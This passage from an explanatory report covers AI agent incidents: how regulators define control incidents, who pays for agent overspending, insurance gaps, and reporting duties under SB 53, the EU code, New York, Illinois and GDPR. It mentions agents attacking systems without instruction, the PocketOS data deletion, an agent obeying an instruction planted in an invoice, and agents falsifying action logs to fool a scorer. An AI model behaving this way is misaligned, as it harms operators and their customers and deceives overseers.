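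These agencies define a control incident as agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents clearly meet this definition, and the PocketOS deletion probably does. An agent that obeys an instruction planted in an invoice doesn't meet it, because an attacker directed the action, even if the owner has completely lost control of the agent. The $50,000 ledger loop probably doesn't meet it either, because the agent was doing its job with permissions it had been given. A company that used this definition to decide what to investigate would miss both of these cases.

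### Who pays

When an agent overspends, the customer usually owes the money, and any refund depends on the provider's generosity. AWS was generous to the DN42 operator but OpenAI wasn't to dev112, and neither case suggests that the customer had a right to a refund. A company should therefore not count on a refund and should set its spending cap at a sum it can afford to lose.

Insurance may not cover the losses an agent causes. General liability policies mostly cover injury to other people and damage to their property, so they are unlikely to pay a company's own cloud bill or replace its own deleted records. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk. Cyber insurance may pay to restore data after a break-in, but depending on the policy's wording, a deletion by an agent using a valid password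 may not count as one. Deployers should ask their insurer about this case in advance.

IMDA says companies remain responsible for what their agents do, and advises them to set out each party's obligations in their contracts. Lowenstein Sandler asks whether a supplier must tell a customer about an incident that starts in the supplier's own systems, or at one of its subcontractors, and reaches the customer's systems, a question few customers are likely to have asked. The firm also warns that unread logs can affect later disputes over when a company should have known about an incident and whom it should have told.

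### Who must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest models, so neither PocketOS nor the owner of the ledger agent would have anything to report under it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model, and theft or alteration of its weights (the numbers that make up the model), count only if they cause death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The only other qualifying incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

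The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower threshold for companies that have signed it. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

| Harm | Report under SB 53? | Report under the EU code? |
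|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Only with death, injury, catastrophic harm or the specified kind of deception | Yes, if it causes one of the listed serious harms |
| Cost escalation | Practically never | Only if the loss amounts to serious harm to property |
| Security breach | Only with death, injury or catastrophic harm | Yes, if it is serious and related to the model |
| Dependency failure | Only if it leads to one of the incidents above | Yes, if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes another listed harm |

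New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which describes Illinois's SB 315 as similar. Both laws largely follow California's approach, so they probably cover the four harms in much the same way as California's law. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls its law the first in any state to do so.

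The attack on Hugging Face shows how high California's bar is. Nobody died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The only category that might fit is deception, since some agents falsified their action logs. But they did so to fool an automatic scorer, which may not legally count as deceiving OpenAI. Under the EU code, the attack looks much more like a reportable cyber security breach. The October 2026 theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance far exceeded $1 billion, but people directed it, so it probably falls outside California's SB 53 even if they used a frontier model.

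These deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't search its records may never face a deadline. The reports go to governments, not victims. Services Australia needed to hear from OpenAI in mid-August, and a confidential report to an office in California wouldn't have helped. The October practices include contacting affected parties, but the practices are voluntary.

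For most companies that use agents, ordinary data protection law matters more than any of this. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, accidentally destroying personal data can count as a breach, as leaking it can. If the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS had been in Europe, they might have had 72 hours from learning of the deletion to notify their regulator, during the same weekend they were trying to work out who had booked which car.
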